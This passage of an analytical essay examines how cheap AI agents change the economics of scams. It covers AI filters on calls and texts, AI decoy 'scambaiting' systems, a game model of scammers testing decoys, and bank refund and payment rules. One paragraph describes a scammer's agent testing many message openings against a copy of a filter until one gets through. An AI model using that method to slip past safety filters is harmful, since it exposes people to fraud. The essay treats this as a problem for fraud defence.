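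Newer filters examine the content of conversations. R Street Institute's *Scams Were Already Awful. Then They Got AI* (2026) describes software that analyses calls and texts on the user's phone and warns them when the dialogue resembles a known scam. The article doesn't give detection or false-alarm rates, which are needed to judge how useful the warnings are.

Suppose the software catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 2% of honest conversations (both rates are invented). If ten in 1,000 conversations are scams, it gives nine correct warnings and about 20 false ones, and people may learn to ignore them. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about one false warning for every nine correct ones. Warnings are also more likely to be correct when scams are more common. If 100 in 1,000 conversations were scams and the false alarm rate stayed at 2%, the software would give 90 correct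 warnings and 18 false ones.

The filter's price is no longer a serious obstacle. With 500 tokens of instructions, DeepSeek's model could judge a short text for about 0.02 cents, so checking 5,000 messages a year would cost less than a dollar. The defender also has to check honest messages, so if one in 100 messages is a scam, it spends about 1.8 cents per scam examined. That is roughly 30 times what the scammer's model costs per opening message, but still little compared with a possible loss of $70.

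For about eight cents, a scammer's agent could write 100 openings, test them on a copy of the filter and keep whichever gets through. Disguising the whole scam is harder, because at some point the scammer has to ask for money. Cheap AI should therefore help the defender more when a filter can read the conversation up to that request, and less when the target has moved to an app without a filter or trusts the scammer more than the warning.

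Institutions that receive floods of reports are worse off. A model can read a bug report for a fraction of a cent, but the maintainers still need to know whether the flaw is real. If a model can reproduce the flaw by running the program, much of the maintainers' disadvantage disappears. An official who receives 1,000 invented stories about Medicaid can't test them this way.

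## Defences that waste the attacker's conversations or stop the payment

A scammer who gets past the filters still has to spend time on each person who replies and then collect the money. Defenders can interfere with both steps. In his 2012 paper, Herley suggested adding false targets to the population so that attackers would waste effort on people who would never pay.

### Why decoys work better against people than against agents

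A decoy is a pretend victim who answers the scammer, asks questions and keeps promising to pay. In Herley's formula for the attacker's return, each decoy is a false positive that costs the attacker C, the cost of one conversation. One victim brings in G, enough to cover the cost of G / C decoys. The table uses G = $90 from the earlier example. It assumes that the scammer can't tell decoys from victims, and that each decoy costs the defender one cent to run.

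| Scammer's cost per conversation | Decoys needed to cancel the gain from one victim | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 9 | $0.09 |
| $1 | 90 | $0.90 |
| 10 cents | 900 | $9 |
| 1 cent | 9,000 | $90 |

If a decoy conversation costs the defender one cent and the scammer pays people $10 per conversation, the defender can cancel a $90 gain by spending nine cents. The defender would have to spend the full $90 if the scammer instead used an agent that cost one cent per conversation.

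Decoys are still useful against agents because they can reveal the accounts where a scammer receives money, so that banks can close them. They can also tie up the human specialists who take over to ask for a large sum. If a specialist has time for 20 targets a month and 10 are decoys, only 10 real people can be targeted, however cheaply an agent handled the earlier conversations.

### What scammers tell AI decoys

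Hobbyists have long wasted scammers' time by hand, which is called scambaiting. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, evaluated an automated version that a company ran for five months. Posing as ten invented people, a ChatGPT-based system wrote to 2,638 email addresses that scammers had used. It got replies from 1,285 of them, and 466 (17.7% of the total) gave details of an account for receiving the victim's money. This took about ten messages and a week on average. (The paper's headline rate of 32% counts only scammers who replied, but 466 out of 1,285 is 36%.)

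A person had to approve every message. Letting that person edit the messages didn't produce more accounts, but it cut the average time to get one from nine days to four. The company passed the account details to banks. How much the scammers lost depends on how many accounts the banks closed, which the paper doesn't report.

Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, studied slower scams that build trust first. Their system, Chatterbox, ran social media accounts for 37 invented people and waited for scammers to contact them. In seven weeks, 4,725 scammer accounts did, and Chatterbox talked to 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over eight days, and the longest had 487. The language model cost just over $2 a day.

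Chatterbox obtained payment details much less often. It got a Cash App account in about 3.7% of conversations and a cryptocurrency address in 2.9%, typically after 70 messages or more. Both rates were 7.7% in conversations that moved to WhatsApp. The type of scam probably explains much of the difference between the two systems, since a scammer posing as a friend has good reason to wait before mentioning money.

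Decoys also need accounts, and the 37 characters had to share eight on WhatsApp. They were grouped by first name, so a scammer already talking to one Alex on WhatsApp couldn't start talking to another there. Earlier versions of Chatterbox had failed because models from OpenAI and Meta often refused to reveal the characters' invented personal details, and wrote long, unnatural replies that led some scammers to ask whether they were talking to an AI.

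In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained payment details from 30 of 53 sellers of illicit video chats on Telegram. A person checked every message, which limited the size of the experiment.

Decoys can harm people who are forced to run scams. A trafficked worker who spends a week on a decoy may be punished for missing a quota.

### How scammers test whether a target is real

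In most of Chatterbox's conversations, scammers asked questions to test whether the target was genuine. They asked for a selfie in 20% of conversations. Chatterbox could send AI-generated pictures of people who don't exist, but it couldn't join a video call. Some scammers wrote "alaye", a word Nigerian scammers use to recognise each other and avoid wasting time. Chatterbox asked what it meant, as a real victim probably would have.

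Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, modelled this contest as a game. The scammer starts with a belief, *b*, that the target is a real victim, and updates it after each message *m* using Bayes' rule:

new *b* = P(*m* | victim) × *b* / [P(*m* | victim) × *b* + P(*m* | decoy) × (1 − *b*)]

For example, if a decoy is twice as likely as a victim to send a certain message, a scammer who was 70% sure that the target was a victim becomes 54% sure after receiving it. The scammer then decides whether to continue, test the target further or give up. The scammer loses 5 points for each turn with a decoy and gains 100 for a payment from a victim.

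In simulations, scamming became unprofitable once decoys made up about 55–60% of targets. But scammers who expect many decoys give up sooner, which leaves each decoy less time to obtain account details. The share of decoys that obtained them fell from 39% when decoys were 5% of targets to 3.5% when they were 80%. The total number of times decoys obtained account details was highest when they made up about 45% of targets.

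The break-even point depends on each turn of conversation being expensive for the scammer. In a $70 scam, a cost of 5 points per turn would equal $3.50, about 7,000 times what a reply costs with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Satyam and colleagues cut the cost per turn to an eighth, the scammer's average gain per conversation rose from 29 to 40 points. Scammers also no longer gave up on anyone, and the share of decoys that obtained account details rose from 22% to 32%.

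The simulated scammer started with 50 accounts for receiving money and lost one each time a decoy obtained its details. When conversations cost less, the accounts ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758. The scammer's total gain was therefore almost the same in both cases, about 22,000 points. Real scammers can replace lost accounts, so the benefit of exposing an account depends on how quickly and cheaply they can replace it.

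The paper also concludes that defenders come out ahead if both sides improve at the same pace. Its "equal-pace" comparison provides little evidence for this, because the decoys' skill at imitation is always further along than the scammers' skill at detection, for example 0.75 against 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1.

### Cutting sellers off from card payments

An attacker can copy a script, a website or an AI model at almost no cost, so taking one away does little damage. But to get a new way to receive money, the attacker usually needs the cooperation of someone else, such as a bank, who can refuse.

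In 2011, researchers tested this by buying goods advertised in spam and tracing the card payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless* why such banks are hard to replace. Few accept sellers this risky, and opening an account can take weeks. The bank also commonly holds back 10% of the seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. By comparison, a seller can replace a website's address in minutes for a few dollars.

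For about two years, McCoy and colleagues followed 25 sales networks selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. During that time, owners of the genuine brands began making test purchases to identify the sellers' banks and then complaining to the card companies, which could fine the banks. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days.

After a complaint, the seller had moved to a new bank by the researchers' next successful purchase in 69% of cases, and in 21% the researchers could no longer buy anything. But purchases also stopped after 18% of the accounts that closed without a known complaint, so complaints didn't clearly put more sellers out of business. They did make staying in business more expensive. A test purchase cost tens of dollars, while a seller forced to change banks could lose the money held back, often more than $1 million.

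Persistence seems to have mattered. In late 2011, one large software company began pursuing every network that sold counterfeit copies of its products, including each new account they opened. Soon afterwards, a member of an underground forum wrote that all these networks had closed. (At least two had survived by removing that company's products from their sites.)

Some medicine sellers adapted by demanding photo ID to keep out investigators, which also drove away customers, and one marketer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others disguised their sales in card records as groceries or cosmetics. By 2016, according to a talk listed by USENIX (2016), sellers of counterfeit goods had come to depend on "bullet-proof" card processing services designed to withstand such complaints.

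### Making banks pay for scams

Scammers who talk to their victims mostly ask for bank transfers or cryptocurrency. In *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, the victim makes the transfer, so banks have often refused to refund it. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation, which found that in 2023 three large banks refunded victims of such scams on the payment network Zelle only 12% of the time.

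Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund victims unless the customer was complicit or grossly negligent. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Frontier Economics' *APP fraud evaluation final summary report* (2026) gives the maximum refund as £85,000 per claim, and The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* notes that firms can deduct up to £100.

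Victims got back £316 million in the rules' first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in the scams the rules cover, according to the UK's payments regulator (PSR, 2026). Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless.

Refunds give banks a reason to stop the next scam payment, though they don't take money away from the scammer. Making the receiving firm share the cost matters because only that firm can close a money mule's account. Before the refund rules began, the rate of fraud by value at smaller receiving firms was 41 times the rate at the 14 largest banking groups, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*.

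Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the rules had reduced losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams, or about £2,100 per scam prevented. But losses were already falling. Plenitude Consulting puts them at £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% lower than a year earlier, so it is hard to tell exactly how much of the later decline the rules caused.

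Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* found that the measured benefits appeared to exceed the costs. The evaluation covers only the first year and draws no conclusions about long-running scams, including romance scams that might take an agent weeks.

A bank that applies the £100 deduction pays nothing when a customer loses £50 to a delivery-fee scam, unless the customer counts as vulnerable. It therefore has little financial reason to stop small thefts, which cheap agents have done most to make worthwhile.

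Scammers can also ask for payment by a method the rules don't cover. Which? lists card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency among the exclusions. Firms refund 97% of claims under the rules, but only 65% across all APP scams. The PSR leaves international payments out of its refund figures, so if scammers switched to them, the figures could improve while victims lost just as much. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the PSR planned to begin a formal consultation in December 2026, partly because so many losses are still not refunded.

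Singapore and Australia make reimbursement depend on whether a company met its duties. Under Singapore's framework, introduced in December 2024, a bank covers a phishing loss if it neglected specific duties, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank met its duties but a phone company didn't, the phone company pays. Otherwise the victim bears the loss. The framework doesn't cover payments that victims chose to make, which excludes most romance and investment scams.

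Australia passed a law in 2025 that requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps against scams, and allows victims to seek compensation from those that don't. The law covers the companies whose services scammers use to find people, while the UK's refund rules make only payment firms pay. But a company that has met its duties under the Australian law has less reason to look for better defences than a UK bank, which has to pay even if it took reasonable steps.

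### Delays, name checks and cash limits

UK banks can hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. The delay gives the victim time to have doubts or talk to someone else, but it also gives the scammer time to reassure the victim. At the prices calculated earlier, DeepSeek's model could keep up a romance over those days for less than a dollar. The delay is therefore more likely to work if someone at the bank speaks to the victim before releasing the money.

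Delays also affect honest people. In an invented example, suppose 100 of every million payments are scams. If a bank holds the 5,000 payments that look most suspicious and catches 60 scams, it also delays 4,940 honest payments, or about 82 for every scam it catches. Some of the delayed payments could be house deposits or wages.

UK banks also check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. The check can expose a scammer who claims to be the tax office but uses a mule's account. It does nothing against a marketplace seller who gives the mule's name as their own.

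Crypto kiosks, machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency, let victims avoid their bank's checks once they have withdrawn the cash. Since 2024, California has limited each customer to $1,000 a day with any one kiosk operator. At that rate, an average romance-scam transfer of $4,600 takes five days. Victims can get around the limit by using several operators' kiosks, and the limit doesn't affect a $70 theft.

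### Halving the payments that arrive

Let V be the amount a victim tries to send and *k* the share that reaches the attacker after banks have blocked or recovered some payments and launderers have taken their cut. The gain from a victim is then

G = *k* × V − C

When C is close to zero, halving *k* halves G. The table shows the profit from pursuing everyone in the earlier example of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are viable and would each send $90.

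| Cost of one conversation | All payments arrive | Conversation costs twice as much | Half the payments arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $80,000 | $70,000 | $35,000 |
| 1 cent | $89,000 | $88,000 | $44,000 |
| 0.1 cents | $89,900 | $89,800 | $44,900 |
| Nothing | $90,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 |

As conversations get cheaper, doubling their price reduces the scammer's profit by less and less, but stopping half of the payments always removes at least half of the profit. Even with half of the payments stopped, the scam is still profitable. At one cent per conversation, it breaks even if about one person in 4,500 is viable, compared with one in 9,000 when every payment arrives.

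Stopping payments also reduces the number of attempts if scammers compete until the average attempt just breaks even. In the earlier example with a $10 million ceiling, scammers paying one cent per attempt made 999 million attempts a year. If half of the money reaches them, they make 499 million, so the public wastes about half as much time on scam attempts.

Victims benefit most when the bank blocks the payment or gets the money back. If *k* falls only because launderers charge more, the scammer earns less from each victim, but the victim loses just as much.

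None of this restrains a stalker or a political campaign, because neither needs a payment from the person it targets. Decoys wouldn't help much either, because a stalker already knows whom to contact, and a campaign that uses a cheap agent loses about a cent each time it argues with a decoy.
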